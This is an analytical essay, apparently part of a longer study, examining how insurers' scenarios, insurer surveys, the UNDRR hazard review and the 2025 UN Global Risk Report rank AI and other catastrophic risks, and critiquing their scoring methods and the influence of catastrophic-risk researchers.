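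Some of the centre's work has changed what insurers do. Its 2015 report *Business Blackout* described a hypothetical cyberattack that damages generators and leaves millions of people on the US East Coast without electricity. Lloyd's adopted the scenario as a stress test, and each syndicate (a group of investors in its market) must report every year on how it would cope. Pool Re, Britain's terrorism insurer, credited another of the centre's reports with helping to persuade the Treasury and other government offices that its cover should extend to cyberterrorism. A company that sells a model using the centre's framework said the model's customers were responsible for 60% of insurance that explicitly covers cyber risks.

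Cambridge wrote this account for a national research assessment that rewards evidence of impact, and much of it comes from letters by the centre's partners. It is still stronger evidence of influence than a name in the acknowledgements, because a compulsory stress test is a definite change in practice. But Lloyd's published the $3.5 trillion scenario for general information and says that it neither replaces nor informs the compulsory scenarios.

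Academic researchers therefore had much more control over these figures than Anders Sandberg or any other adviser had over the Forum's scores. They also had closer ties to their publisher than most advisers have, since Lloyd's had paid the centre to develop an earlier index of risks to cities.

### What insurers' surveys rank

Insurers also publish opinion surveys, which are quicker to produce and cover far more risks. These are the results for the two technology categories:

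| Survey | Respondents | Cyber | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allianz 2025 | Business risk experts | 1st | 10th, as "new technologies" |
| Allianz 2026 | 3,338 business risk experts | 1st | 2nd |
| AXA 2025 | 3,595 experts | 3rd | 4th |
| AXA 2026 | 4,345 experts | 4th | 1st |

The *Allianz Risk Barometer* (Allianz Commercial, 2026) surveyed respondents about threats to businesses and let them select up to three risks for each industry. Cyber incidents were chosen by 42% of respondents and AI by 32%. These percentages measure how many people consider a risk one of their main concerns, not how likely or costly they think it is.

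For its *Future Risks Report* (2025), AXA asked respondents to pick the top five risks to society over the next five to ten years from a list of 25. Each first choice earned five points, each second choice four, and so on down to one for a fifth. A risk that 10% of respondents put first would score the same as one that 50% put fifth.

AXA's own employees made up 82% of the "experts" in its 2025 survey, which included all staff, whatever their specialism. The other 18% came from AXA's professional networks, mainly in finance. Many worked in risk management and presumably understood insurance well, but that doesn't make them experts on AI. Of the experts surveyed, 89% thought insurers had an important role in protecting people from future risks, which is not surprising given where they worked.

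Changes to the categories may account for some of AI's rise in both surveys. Allianz Commercial's *Allianz Risk Barometer 2026* (2026) shows that the AI entry was called "new technologies" a year earlier, with AI only as an example. AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026) shows that AXA cut its list from 25 risks to 20 for 2026. The old list had separate entries for disruptive technologies, autonomous systems and the ethics of technology. If AXA removed any of these, people who would have chosen them may have chosen AI instead.

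Concern has probably grown as well. In Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026), AI also rose from seventh to second in the public's ranking of risks. Of the experts who ranked it among their top risks, only 9% thought the authorities were well prepared. *AI tops AXA's risk ranking* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the insurance broker WTW found policyholders questioning their cover for losses from generative AI.

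It is difficult to tell how much of this concern is about misuse. Allianz Commercial's *Allianz Risk Barometer 2026 Executive Presentation* (2026) includes ordinary network failures and fines under cyber incidents, along with cybercrime and ransomware. Its examples for AI include misinformation, legal liability and problems putting the technology to use, so a manager worried about an expensive chatbot that doesn't work could reasonably choose AI.

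In its 2025 survey, AXA asked people who chose cyber risks for their main concern, which gives a better indication of how many had deliberate attacks in mind. Among the experts, 39% named cyberwarfare and the shutdown of essential services, 25% impersonation or damage to reputation, and 13% extortion. At least half, and probably about three quarters, were thinking mainly of deliberate attacks. A similar question about AI that separated crime, accidents and loss of control would make AI's first place much more informative.

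Swiss Re, a reinsurer, uses a third approach in its yearly SONAR report. Its underwriters and other specialists submit early signs of new risks. A team then selects which to include and groups them by their likely effect on insurance and how soon it might come. This process resembles a horizon scan more than a poll, but the team selects risks according to what matters to one company's business.

Academics play little visible part in AXA's ranking. Thomas Gomart, director of the French Institute of International Relations, wrote an opinion piece on geopolitics for the 2025 edition. AXA has also committed more than €300 million to over 800 research projects since 2008. But according to AXA (2024), its staff supply most of the expert answers and its risk management teams analyse the data.

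### Losses outside the model

The losses Lloyd's estimates far exceed what insurers would pay. Customers worldwide paid just over $9 billion for cyber insurance in 2022, so even the mildest scenario would cost about 240 times that amount. Many policies also would not cover the worst attacks. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair another state's ability to function, because no insurer could afford to cover the losses.

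As a measure of harm, lost GDP leaves out death, fear and loss of freedom except where they reduce output. It hardly counts stolen money, which passes from one person to another, and spending on repairs can raise GDP. Lost GDP omits relatively little of the harm from a payment outage, but it would be a poor measure of the harm from an engineered pandemic.

Lloyd's has applied the same method to a human pandemic. Insurance Business reports estimated losses of $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion, or 1.1% to 6.4% of world GDP over five years. On the same scale, the extreme cyberattack would cost about 2.5%. If a disaster killed 10% of humanity, the usual threshold for a global catastrophe, and output fell in proportion, the world would lose around 10% of its output in every year that followed. Even the worst pandemic in the Lloyd's series is therefore probably milder than the events that catastrophic-risk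 researchers study.

Insurers have practical reasons to stop there. They can hold capital to cover a decade of heavy losses, but no amount of capital would help them pay claims after civilisation had collapsed. A rule that requires them to survive a 1-in-200-year loss also gives them little reason to model much rarer ones.

In 2014, the Future of Humanity Institute estimated the loss from technological catastrophes at $200 billion a year, counting all future output. If Lloyd's percentages cover five years, its figure for the cyberattack is about $28 billion a year. Lloyd's counted only five years of output and assumed a recovery by the third, so its results could not include an irreversible disaster. But the institute's probability came from a conference poll, and few regulators would let an insurer set its capital based on such a poll.

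## The United Nations review of hazards that could escalate to catastrophe

In September 2023 the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) published *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing note by Stauffer and colleagues. They reviewed the 302 hazards on an official UN list and selected ten that could grow into a global catastrophe or cause human extinction. Such outcomes would be worse than the disasters insurers model, from which the world economy could recover. AI could not be among the ten because the list had no entry for it.

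The list belongs to the Hazard Information Profiles, a set of standard descriptions of hazards from hail to cholera. UNDRR compiled them with the International Science Council, an umbrella body for scientific academies and unions, and published them in 2020 and 2021. Governments and UN agencies use them to name hazards consistently when they plan for disasters and record losses. *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025) reports that the Maldives, for example, matched local hazard names with the official terms and used the results in its disaster strategy for 2024–2030. Officials who work from the list may not count or plan for a hazard that has no entry.

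### Who wrote the note and who paid

Four of the note's seven authors studied catastrophic risk professionally. Maxime Stauffer and Konrad Seifert worked at the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, and Lara Mani and Lalitha Sundaram at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The others were Jenty Kirsch-Wood of UNDRR, Anne-Sophie Stevance of the International Science Council and Sarah Dryhurst of University College London. No World Economic Forum board has had close to this share of catastrophic-risk researchers.

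The Simon Institute, a partner with a strong interest in the subject, also paid for the literature review and the survey behind the note. UNDRR and the council had commissioned the review. The institute had limited room to steer the results, since the hazards came from an existing list and the survey went to expert groups linked to UNDRR. Its funding probably had more effect on whether the project happened than on its results.

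CSER's work had reached the same officials earlier. In 2019 UNDRR and the council asked the research programme Integrated Research on Disaster Risk (IRDR) to draw up an agenda for disaster science. The result was ISC-UNDRR-IRDR's *A Framework for Global Science in Support of Risk-informed Sustainable Development* (2021). CSER (2022) reported that the framework cited several pieces of CSER research and presented a CSER report on linking science and policy as an example of best practice. Clarissa Rios Rojas, the CSER researcher who also took part in the World Health Organization's companion scan, was in the framework's expert review group.

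These citations are fairly good evidence of influence, but CSER's headline overstated it. According to the headline, the research framework supported making existential risk a priority for the Sendai Framework, the UN's 2015 agreement on reducing disaster risk. But existential risk was evidently one research topic among many, and none of the titles of the research framework's nine priorities mentions it. The priorities cover subjects such as inequality, governance and regional science, and the one on technology is mainly about using technology to reduce risk. The summary does call today's dangers seemingly existential, but mostly in connection with the climate and collapsing ecosystems.

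Two officials, Kirsch-Wood and Stevance, helped to edit that framework, then co-authored the 2023 note and helped to lead the revision of the official hazard list.

### From 302 hazards to ten

Sundaram and Mani began the work by reviewing the literature. On 9 September 2022, experts met online to challenge the approach, suggest further reading and refine the survey. In the survey, specialists then judged which of the 302 hazards might escalate to a global or existential catastrophe, and by what mechanism. Stauffer and colleagues used 254 of the responses. The results were discussed at a second online meeting on 17 March 2023.

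The authors chose the ten hazards on which respondents agreed most:

agreement = yes answers / (yes answers + no answers)

All 26 people who gave a view on international armed conflict thought it could escalate, so agreement was 100%. For flash floods, 38 of the 77 people who gave a view thought so, or 49%. The review left out any hazard with fewer than five responses.

This formula doesn't account for how many people answered. Suppose five specialists say yes to hazard A and none say no, while 60 say yes to hazard B and five say no. A scores 100% and B scores 92%, so A ranks higher, even though there is much better evidence that specialists take B seriously.

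A simple correction is to add one imaginary yes and one imaginary no to every hazard before calculating its percentage. A then scores 6/7, or 86%, and B scores 61/67, or 91%, so B ranks above A. Armed conflict would fall only slightly, to 27/28, or 96%.

A hazard with few answers can also reach the top ten by chance. If 60% of all specialists believed that a hazard could escalate, five picked at random would all say yes about 8% of the time (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08). Among 100 such hazards, about eight would score 100%, nearly enough to fill the list. Stauffer and colleagues reported the number of answers only for armed conflict and flash floods, so readers cannot tell how many of the top ten had scores based on only a few answers.

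The survey also went to specialists in eight types of hazard, who presumably answered mostly about their own subjects. The scores for algae and floods may therefore come from different people with different ideas of what "escalate" means. The World Health Organization adjusted for generous and harsh scorers in its companion scan, but a percentage of yes answers includes no such adjustment. Nor is it a measure of likelihood or size. A hazard would score 100% if everyone thought it had a one-in-a-million chance of escalating, but 50% if half the respondents thought escalation certain and the other half ruled it out.

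Stauffer and colleagues could reply that they never meant to rank the hazards. They said that the order of their table had no significance and that its ten hazards were not an exhaustive list. They wanted examples from which to work out what escalating hazards have in common, and a rough selection may be good enough for that.

The review found ten characteristics common to hazards that could escalate to catastrophe, including exponential growth, global reach and the ability to overwhelm emergency services. The researchers hoped that governments could use these to prepare for hazards nobody has thought of yet. This is a sensible aim, but to show that a characteristic distinguishes escalating hazards, they also needed to check that most of the other 292 hazards lack it. Flash floods, for example, can also overwhelm emergency services. The researchers illustrated the problems these characteristics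 create for governments with disasters such as Hurricane Katrina and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. They said these disasters involved hazards with limited potential to escalate, so the problems are not unique to catastrophic hazards.

### Algal blooms but no asteroids

The table shows the ten hazards and the entries they seem to correspond to. The last column shows what happened to those entries when UNDRR and the council revised the list in 2025.

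| Selected hazard | Entry in the 2021 list | 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| Volcanic gases and aerosols | Same | Kept |
| Deadly pandemics | Separate entries for pandemic influenza, Covid-19 and other diseases | Still separate |
| Antimicrobial resistance | Same, plus an entry for resistant microorganisms | Merged into one |
| Harmful algal blooms | Same | Kept |
| Nuclear agents and nuclear winter | Nuclear agents | Kept, without nuclear winter |
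| Radiation agents | Same | Merged with radioactive material |
| Infrastructure disruption | Unclear, perhaps the cyber entry "Disrupt" | "Disrupt" absorbed into other cyber entries |
| Hazards related to the Internet of Things (connected devices) | Same | Absorbed into other cyber entries |
| International armed conflict | Same | Kept |
| Environmental degradation from conflict | Same | Kept |

The most surprising choice is harmful algal blooms, which are growths of algae that poison shellfish, kill fish or use up the oxygen in the water. Stauffer and colleagues wrote that the blooms occur in almost all aquatic environments and are becoming more frequent, severe and widespread. They can ruin fish farms and make people ill. But under the note's definition, a global catastrophe would usually mean about 800 million deaths, and Stauffer and colleagues did not explain how these harms could lead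 to anything on that scale. Their section on blooms ends with the possibility of "a major environmental crisis".

The most likely explanation is that the wording was loose and few people answered. People can easily agree that a hazard "may" have the potential to escalate, especially if it is already spreading across borders and getting worse with climate change. A small group of marine specialists who see this happening could well have agreed unanimously. A weaker explanation is that respondents reached blooms before they had settled on a strict standard. Blooms were first among the 88 biological hazards in the official list, but nothing shows that the survey followed that order.

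Some of the other choices have similar problems. The authors ended their discussion of connected devices with "significant cybersecurity crises", which are also well short of a catastrophe. For antimicrobial resistance, they cited 4.95 million deaths associated with it in 2019, or about 0.06% of the world's population. Nuclear winter clearly belongs on the list. In the study they cited, smoke from a nuclear war blocks so much sunlight that up to 5 billion people could starve.

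The absence of all nine extraterrestrial hazards from the top ten is just as odd. The official list included meteorite impacts and near-Earth objects, and Stauffer and colleagues themselves gave an asteroid impact as an example of an event that could directly cause extinction. Perhaps too few astronomers responded, or they disagreed about whether such a rare event counts. Stauffer and colleagues wrote that the survey results aligned with the research on catastrophic risk, which is true of nuclear war and pandemics but much less so of algae and asteroids.

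The authors also had some say in naming the hazards. The official list had no "deadly pandemics" entry, so they must have combined or renamed several diseases, though they did not explain how. Under this heading, they included engineered pathogens, which they considered less likely than natural ones to cause a pandemic but possibly more dangerous. These were both pathogens made "with malicious intent" and those that scientists make for basic research. Misuse and accidents therefore share a heading, as in Bostrom's 2002 paper.

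### How AI got into the text

Stauffer and colleagues added AI and climate change to the note because respondents pointed out that both were missing. They gave each a section after the ten hazards and described the two as the processes most able to create or worsen other dangers. They did not report how many respondents had named either one.

The gap for AI was larger than the gap for climate change. The authors wrote that the list failed to represent climate change, "including resulting heatwaves and sea level rises", but it already had entries for both. It had no entry for AI or for any specific harm from AI. A respondent who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could have said yes to "biological agents", but that answer would not have shown that AI was the reason. The Forum's 2015 survey had hidden fears of misaligned AI in much the same way.

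The section on AI is longer than the section on any of the ten selected hazards, and misuse features prominently in it. Stauffer and colleagues warned that states and other groups might use AI for propaganda, surveillance, cyberwarfare and autonomous weapons, and that its misuse in biotechnology could produce deadlier pathogens. They also discussed systems that pursue the wrong goals and accidents, such as software that unintentionally escalates a political crisis.

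Some of the sources for these warnings were led by people who also contributed to the note. For cyberwarfare and propaganda, the note cited *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report co-led by CSER's Shahar Avin, who was also one of the experts who gave feedback on the note. For the section's gravest claim, that AI is an existential risk in its own right, it cited an earlier study that Stauffer had led for UNDRR. The claim may well be right, but the citation isn't independent support, because the study and the note have the same lead author and publisher.

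The evidence on pathogens was indirect. The five works cited included one on how drug-discovery software could design toxic chemicals, one on AI that predicts the shapes of proteins, and one on the 1918 influenza virus, which scientists reconstructed without AI. Together, the works made it plausible that AI could help someone build a dangerous virus, but none showed that it had.

Catastrophic-risk researchers therefore had a great deal of say over the text, but little over the list, which already existed, or the answers, which came from UNDRR's experts. Those answers gave the researchers a reason to discuss AI, but the researchers decided how much space to give it and which dangers to stress.

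### AI and the 2025 revision

Stauffer and colleagues wrote that the note could also inform an update of the profiles, and they presented the absence of AI and climate change from the list as a finding that those revising it could consider.

The note came out at an almost ideal time, a month after UNDRR and the council set up a steering group for the revision in August 2023. Kirsch-Wood and Stevance were two of the three officials who led the work for their organisations. Sundaram and Mani had thanked the group's chair, Virginia Murray of the UK Health Security Agency, among others, for help with their literature review. UNDRR also promoted the note in its *Global Risk Dialogue*, which announced two online events for November 2023, one on the note's implications for research and one on governance, with Kirsch-Wood and Stauffer among the speakers at the first.

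UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025) reports that 330 authors and reviewers from more than 150 organisations took part in the revision, which reduced the list to 281 hazards. IRDR's *UNDRR and ISC Launch Updated Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)* (2025) reports that UNDRR and the council launched the revised list on 18 August 2025. The revised list still had no entry for AI. PreventionWeb's *2025 Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs) online reference* (2025) lists 50 technological hazards, including malware, phishing, tunnel failure and electronic waste.

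The teams added other hazards, including space debris, marine heatwaves, Marburg virus and ammonium nitrate. The technology team could naturally have included AI when it rewrote most of the cyber entries, but it did not. It also removed the entry for connected devices, one of the ten hazards that the note had selected.

One likely reason is that the original list's rules required a hazard to be able to affect a community, have measurable limits in space and time, and be something people could prepare for and respond to. The first edition's working group left out underlying drivers of risk, such as climate change, and complex human activities that covered many hazards. When Stauffer and colleagues called AI a "transformative process", they unintentionally described it as the kind of thing the rules excluded.

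But the rules left room for some AI hazards. The UN's definition of a hazard includes human activities, and an AI-assisted cyberattack is a human activity with a time, a target and known defences. The working group had also made exceptions. Biodiversity loss has been on the list from the start, although it is a slow process with many causes and effects. A proposal for two or three narrow AI hazards might have been more successful than a general warning about the technology.

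Who worked on the revision probably also mattered. The eight members of the technology team came from the Green Climate Fund, the UN Environment Programme, the World Health Organization, the International Telecommunication Union and RINA, an engineering and certification company. None represented an organisation that specialises in AI safety, and none of the revision's contributors was listed with the Simon Institute or CSER. UNDRR had also surveyed 154 people about the profiles. They asked for more pictures, simpler language and more on how hazards interact, but AI was not among the requests that UNDRR and the International Science Council reported.

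At least one team gave a lot of weight to past disasters. The chemists gave ammonium nitrate its own entry because of the number and size of past explosions, and dropped phosphine because incidents with it tended to be small. This is a sound way to choose between chemicals, but if applied to AI, it would favour harms that have already happened, such as fraud, and exclude the unprecedented ones that worried Stauffer and colleagues most.

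There is a reasonable case for leaving AI off the list. Officials use the list to count harmful events, and AI is a tool that can contribute to many of them. The theft from Arup by deepfake video call would count as social engineering, and the spying campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 would count as an advanced persistent threat. A separate AI entry might lead officials to count such cases twice. This argument is strong for most misuse, where a person commits a recognisable offence with AI's help, but weaker for a system that escapes human control, which has no obvious place elsewhere on the list. It also leaves out the list's other purpose, which is to prompt governments to consider dangers they might overlook.

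The preliminary version of the report on the revision, from May 2025, does not mention the 2023 note in its text or references, although it cites an earlier briefing note on systemic risk that UNDRR and the council had helped to produce. The report mentions machine learning only as a way to make the profiles easier for software to use.

The revised profiles pay more attention to how one disaster leads to another, a central concern of the 2023 note. But UNDRR and the council had already recommended work on cascading hazards in the first edition, and users had asked for it, so the change is weak evidence of the note's influence. The new diagrams show only which hazards trigger which others. They leave out dangers that make other hazards more likely or more severe, as Stauffer and colleagues said AI and climate change do.

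Future reviews may still add an entry for AI. UNDRR and the council recommended that these reviews look more closely at some categories to identify emerging hazards. They also introduced a numbering system that lets later editors add hazards to an existing group, as UNDRR's *Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)* (2025) explains. The cyber hazards currently run from TL0101 to TL0107, so an entry on AI-enabled attacks could be added as TL0108 without renumbering the others.

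## The United Nations Global Risk Report

The first *United Nations Global Risk Report* was released in July 2025, according to IISD's *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*. It is based on a list of global risks, including AI, that the UN Secretary-General's office published that month. A month later, the UN's disaster office issued a revised hazard list that did not include AI. Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed a global risk report in 2021 in *Our Common Agenda*, his plan for renewing international cooperation. The plan envisaged an edition every five years and called for better definitions of catastrophic and existential risks, which the report does not attempt.

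A planning unit in Guterres's office ran the project, with support from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), the UN Futures Lab, the University of Denver and a risk institute at the National University of Singapore. The United Nations collected the survey answers between February and May 2024, so they were more than a year old when the report came out. Guterres acknowledged in the preface that circumstances had changed since the survey.

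UNDRR thus supported a list of global risks that includes AI and helped lead the revision of a list of hazards that does not. The lists' different criteria help explain this. A hazard had to have measurable limits in space and time, whereas a global risk only has to be an event or condition that would do significant harm to "a large portion of humanity and the planet".

### From 40 reports to 28 risks

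The UN first drew more than 100 risks from more than 40 well-known risk reports by governments, companies and civil society groups, and sorted them into societal, technological, economic, environmental and political risks. Researchers at the Pardee Center for International Futures in Denver then defined each risk, read the literature on its causes and effects, estimated its likelihood by 2050 and considered its wider impact.

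The UN used this work to draw up a shorter list of risks that had a "non-negligible probability" and would seriously harm both people and ecosystems. The final list includes a widespread debt crisis, so the UN cannot have applied the second condition very strictly. More than 20 specialists from UN agencies and regional commissions reviewed the shorter list between December 2023 and February 2024. Two committees of senior officials, the Deputies Committee and the Executive Committee, endorsed the final 28 risks. The survey opened in February 2024.

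Starting from existing reports helps avoid overlooking something obvious, but it also lets earlier reports shape later ones. A danger that none of the 40 reports had named could make the list only if the Denver researchers or a reviewer added it, and the UN describes no such addition.

The World Economic Forum's yearly report fairly clearly influenced the UN's. The UN had no definition of a global risk, so it wrote one for this report. The definition closely resembles the Forum's, which also refers to "an event or condition" with a large-scale negative impact but counts damage to global GDP as well. Both reports' entries for AI cover intentional and unintentional effects and give generative AI as an example. Borrowing is the simpler explanation, though the UN may have reached the same wording independently. The UN also consulted the Forum, and the National University of Singapore had been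 an academic adviser to the Forum's report in 2017 and 2021.

Counting the global risk reports that include AI will therefore overestimate how many groups independently identified it as a risk. Seth Baum's team reduced this problem in its review for the Global Challenges Foundation by counting ten editions of the Forum's report as one source. Readers cannot make a similar correction for the UN's report because the UN did not name its 40 reports or state how many of them mentioned each risk.

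The UN also left out Denver's likelihood estimates. With them, readers could have compared, for each risk, what researchers concluded from the literature with what survey respondents believed. Few other publishers have had both kinds of judgement for the same list of risks.

### Where misuse appears on the list

None of the report's 28 risks is limited to the misuse of technology. "Negative outcomes of AI and frontier technologies" covers adverse effects "whether intentional or unintentional". Its definition lists inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples. The definition does not mention weapons or loss of human control, although a respondent could include them. It is also narrower than the risk's name, because it refers only to AI and "related technological capabilities", so a respondent worried about synthetic biology might not have counted it here.

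That worry fits more naturally under "biorisks", which the UN defined as the risk to health from disease outbreaks "of natural, accidental, or deliberate origin". A virus that terrorists designed with AI would fit under this entry and four others: new pandemics, weapons of mass destruction (which include biological weapons), AI, and the proliferation of non-state actors such as terrorist groups. Respondents linked biorisks very strongly with new pandemics, which is unsurprising because every pandemic is a disease outbreak.

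The entries for digital risks also do not separate deliberate misuse from other causes. "Breakdown in cybersecurity" includes both malicious attacks and failures to protect systems, and a single political risk covers both deliberate disinformation and honest mistakes. Geoengineering has its own entry, but the definition covers any large-scale manipulation of the climate, whether or not it goes wrong.

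### Who answered the survey

The UN received 1,786 responses and kept 1,111. It removed 511 from people who had completed less than 53% of the questions after the demographic section, 144 from people who had not consented to take part, and 20 that were duplicates or did not fit clearly into one group.

| Group | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Risk experts and academics | 436 | 39.2% |
| Civil society organisations | 387 | 34.8% |
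| Private sector | 106 | 9.5% |
| United Nations staff | 86 | 7.7% |
| Representatives of member states | 83 | 7.5% |
| Others | 13 | 1.2% |

The report's web page, the United Nations' *UN Global Risk Report*, describes everyone except the 83 government representatives as "risk professionals". This description is generous, since fewer than half of those 1,028 people were in the expert group. Even in that group, a "risk expert" could be someone who assesses loans for a bank. The UN asked respondents about their fields of expertise but did not publish the answers, so it is unclear how many knew much about AI or biology.

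Most of the other respondents already had ties to the UN. The civil society organisations had consultative status with one of its main bodies, and the companies belonged to the UN Global Compact, its business network. This may partly explain why respondents thought joint action by several governments was by far the best response to global risks. AXA had a similar difficulty when it asked mostly its own staff whether insurers were important.

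Europe and Northern America accounted for 46.3% of respondents but only about a seventh of the world's population. Central and Southern Asia, with about a quarter of the world's population, accounted for 7.1%. Sub-Saharan Africa was better represented, at 19.7%. The UN does not mention any weighting by region in its description of the method.

AI was among the ten most important risks in only two of the seven regions, Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, and North Africa and Western Asia, which together had 161 respondents. If the UN had given every region equal weight, AI might have ranked somewhat higher overall.

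### What "importance" measures

Respondents rated each risk twice on a scale from 1 to 7. They first rated how likely it was to harm a large part of humanity by 2050, from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely". They then rated how severe the impact would be if it happened, from "no impact at all" to "extremely severe". The UN combined the two ratings into an importance score, which it describes only as a "compound measure".

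The published scores reveal more about the formula. They run from 23.4 for space-based events, such as solar storms and asteroid impacts, to 37.2 for inaction on climate change. Adding two scores on a seven-point scale could give no more than 14, and averaging them no more than 7. Multiplying them can give up to 49, so the formula is almost certainly:

importance = likelihood × severity

AI scored 31.0, which is what a risk would get if it averaged about 5.57 on both scales.

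The UN does not state whether it averaged respondents' likelihood and severity scores before multiplying them. Suppose one respondent gives a risk 7 for both, and another gives it 3 for both. Averaging first gives 5 × 5 = 25. Multiplying each person's scores first gives 49 and 9, which average 29. The second method gives higher scores to risks that some people consider both likely and severe and others consider neither, and AI may well be one of these risks.

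The UN asked about likelihood and severity separately, which was better than the Forum's current practice of asking for one number. But it published only the combined score, so readers cannot tell an unlikely but catastrophic risk from a nearly certain but minor one.

Multiplying the scores also treats them as if they were real quantities. "Extremely likely" counts as seven times as likely as "extremely unlikely", although the true ratio might be a million to one. This exaggerates the importance of very rare events. The severity scale understates the importance of the most severe events, because it stops at 7, as the Forum's impact scale did in 2015. Nobody knows whether the two errors roughly cancel for something like an engineered pandemic.

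Harms that are already happening have an advantage in the importance ranking, since most people will call them likely. The UN also asked when each risk would begin to harm a large part of humanity. The five risks that most respondents considered already present were misinformation, inequality, geopolitical tensions, climate inaction and pollution. All five rank among the top seven for importance.

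AI ranked 17th, but the scores in the middle of the list are very close. If its average on each scale had been a tenth of a point higher, its importance score would have risen to about 32.1, level with new pandemics in 12th place.

A different chart shows that 42% of respondents expected AI to do serious harm within one to seven years, a larger share than for any other risk. IISD's headline therefore calls it a top risk for 2025–2031. But respondents could choose only one period for each risk, and those who thought a risk was already doing harm had a separate option. The 42% shows how many respondents expected AI's worst effects to be close but not yet present, not whether they thought AI would be the most dangerous risk of those years.

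### How AI became a "Global Vulnerability"

The UN then asked respondents how well international institutions could identify a risk before it became a serious threat, reduce its likelihood, and limit the damage if it happened. Respondents again answered on a scale from 1 to 7, and the UN averaged the three scores to measure preparedness. It used the term "Global Vulnerabilities" for 11 risks that scored high for importance and low for preparedness, though disaster researchers use the word "vulnerability" differently.

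AI's preparedness score was 4.1, below the average of 4.3 for all 28 risks. That score put AI among the 11, which did not include climate inaction, the most important risk.

The UN describes the vulnerabilities as "a product" of the two scores and shows them in a shaded part of a chart, but it gives no formula or cut-off. One plausible formula reverses the preparedness scale, so that 7 means completely unprepared, and multiplies:

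vulnerability = importance × (8 − preparedness)

AI scores 31.0 × 3.9 = 120.9. Climate inaction scores slightly lower, at 37.2 × 3.2 = 119.0, because respondents thought institutions were better prepared for it.

| Risk | Importance (rank) | Preparedness | Result of the formula | Global Vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mis- and disinformation | 35.4 (3rd) | 4.0 | 141.6 | Yes |
| Cybersecurity breakdown | 31.7 (14th) | 3.9 | 130.0 | Yes |
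| Proliferation of non-state actors | 30.8 (18th) | 3.9 | 126.3 | No |
| New pandemic | 32.1 (12th) | 4.2 | 122.0 | Yes |
| AI and frontier technologies | 31.0 (17th) | 4.1 | 120.9 | Yes |
| Technology-driven power concentration | 30.8 (19th) | 4.1 | 120.1 | Yes |
| Biorisks | 32.3 (11th) | 4.3 | 119.5 | Yes |
| Climate change inaction | 37.2 (1st) | 4.8 | 119.0 | No |
| Weapons of mass destruction | 31.1 (16th) | 4.2 | 118.2 | No |

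Allowing for rounding, since large-scale war falls on the borderline, this formula reproduces the UN's choice with one exception. It would rank the proliferation of non-state actors near the top, but the UN left it out. Non-state actors ranked just above technology-driven power concentration for importance, and respondents thought institutions were less prepared for them. Any rule that uses only these two scores, and favours higher importance and lower preparedness, would therefore include non-state actors if it included power concentration, as the UN did.

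The UN does not explain the omission. It grouped most of its vulnerabilities into technological, environmental and societal clusters, and terrorists and criminals may have seemed out of place in a societal cluster about disease and migration. But this is probably the worst risk to leave out for the study of misuse, because it covers many of the people who would carry out attacks.

The preparedness scores are also less certain than the importance scores. Each respondent assessed preparedness for only five randomly chosen risks, so at most about 200 people rated each one. If individual answers typically varied by 1.5 points, chance alone could move an average by about 0.2 in either direction, which is as large as the difference between the scores for AI and the average risk.

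Respondents rated international institutions 4.2 for identifying AI risks, well below the average of 4.7. The other two parts of AI's score were close to average, at 4.0 for reducing the likelihood of harm (average 4.1) and 4.1 for limiting the damage (also the average). So respondents thought institutions were unusually bad at identifying AI risks, but about as good at dealing with them as with most other risks. If they are right, better monitoring and scientific advice would address the weakness more directly than another emergency plan.

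In the report, Guterres promised a team to study misinformation, standard procedures for complex global shocks by December 2025, and a second edition by December 2026. None of these commitments was specifically about AI or biology, though the procedures could help with a crisis caused by either.

### Four futures without an AI disaster

The UN Futures Lab used the survey to write four scenarios for the years to 2050. In "Breakdown", countries abandon their climate commitments, ice shelves collapse and much of the world faces a "dystopian future". In "Status Quo", governments become deeply distrustful of one another after a fake video campaign shows a country preparing for war against an ally. In "Progress", countries cooperate well enough to contain a new pandemic. In "Breakthrough", governments and companies repair a worldwide cybersecurity failure within hours.

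The fake videos are the only clear case of misuse. The UN does not say whether the pandemic is natural or whether the cyber failure begins with an attack. AI appears mostly as a tool, and cooperation helps countries adopt it safely in "Breakthrough". No scenario involves an AI system beyond human control or ends in human extinction.

The Futures Lab wanted to show how much international cooperation matters, but it changed both the level of cooperation and the disaster between scenarios, so readers cannot separate their effects. Collapsing ice shelves might do more lasting damage than a cyber failure however well governments cooperate. Using the same pandemic in all four scenarios would have been a much fairer comparison. The team ran the scenarios through a computer model at Denver, but the published versions leave out the results.

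### Catastrophic-risk researchers among the reviewers

The report's acknowledgements list several people and organisations that study catastrophic risk. Clarissa Rios Rojas, formerly of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, was one of seven members of the Red Team, which looked for weaknesses in the method, scenarios and drafts. Rios Rojas had already worked on two horizon scans and on the UN-backed research agenda for disaster science.

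The UN thanked a second group for taking part in "consultations and reviews". This group included the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, the Global Challenges Foundation, the World Bank, and the reinsurers Swiss Re and Munich Re. It also included Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University who has written about rare catastrophes, and Marie-Valentine Florin, who contributed the box on gene drives to the Forum's 2015 report.

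These people and organisations were well placed to comment, but the report does not record what they recommended or whether the UN accepted it. It is also unclear which stage they could influence. The summary lists "red team exercises" among the steps that led to the final list of risks, but the detailed account of those steps omits them, and the acknowledgements credit the Red Team only with reviewing the method, scenarios and drafts. The UN also did not give dates for its consultations with outside organisations. Advice given in January 2024 could have changed the list, but a year later only the analysis and the text could still be changed.

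The finished report shows few signs of the reviewers' influence. Researchers from the Simon Institute and CSER had written much of UNDRR's 2023 briefing note, which has a long section on AI and calls it an existential risk. The Global Risk Report does not discuss human extinction, and its definition of AI risk leaves out the dangers those researchers stress most. The separate entries for AI and for technology-driven power concentration would have suited the reviewers, but they would also have suited many people outside the field. The reviewers may have corrected errors or prevented worse choices, which a published report would rarely show.

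Some catastrophic-risk researchers may have contributed to the scores as part of the group of 436 experts and academics, but ten such researchers would have made up less than 1% of the whole sample.

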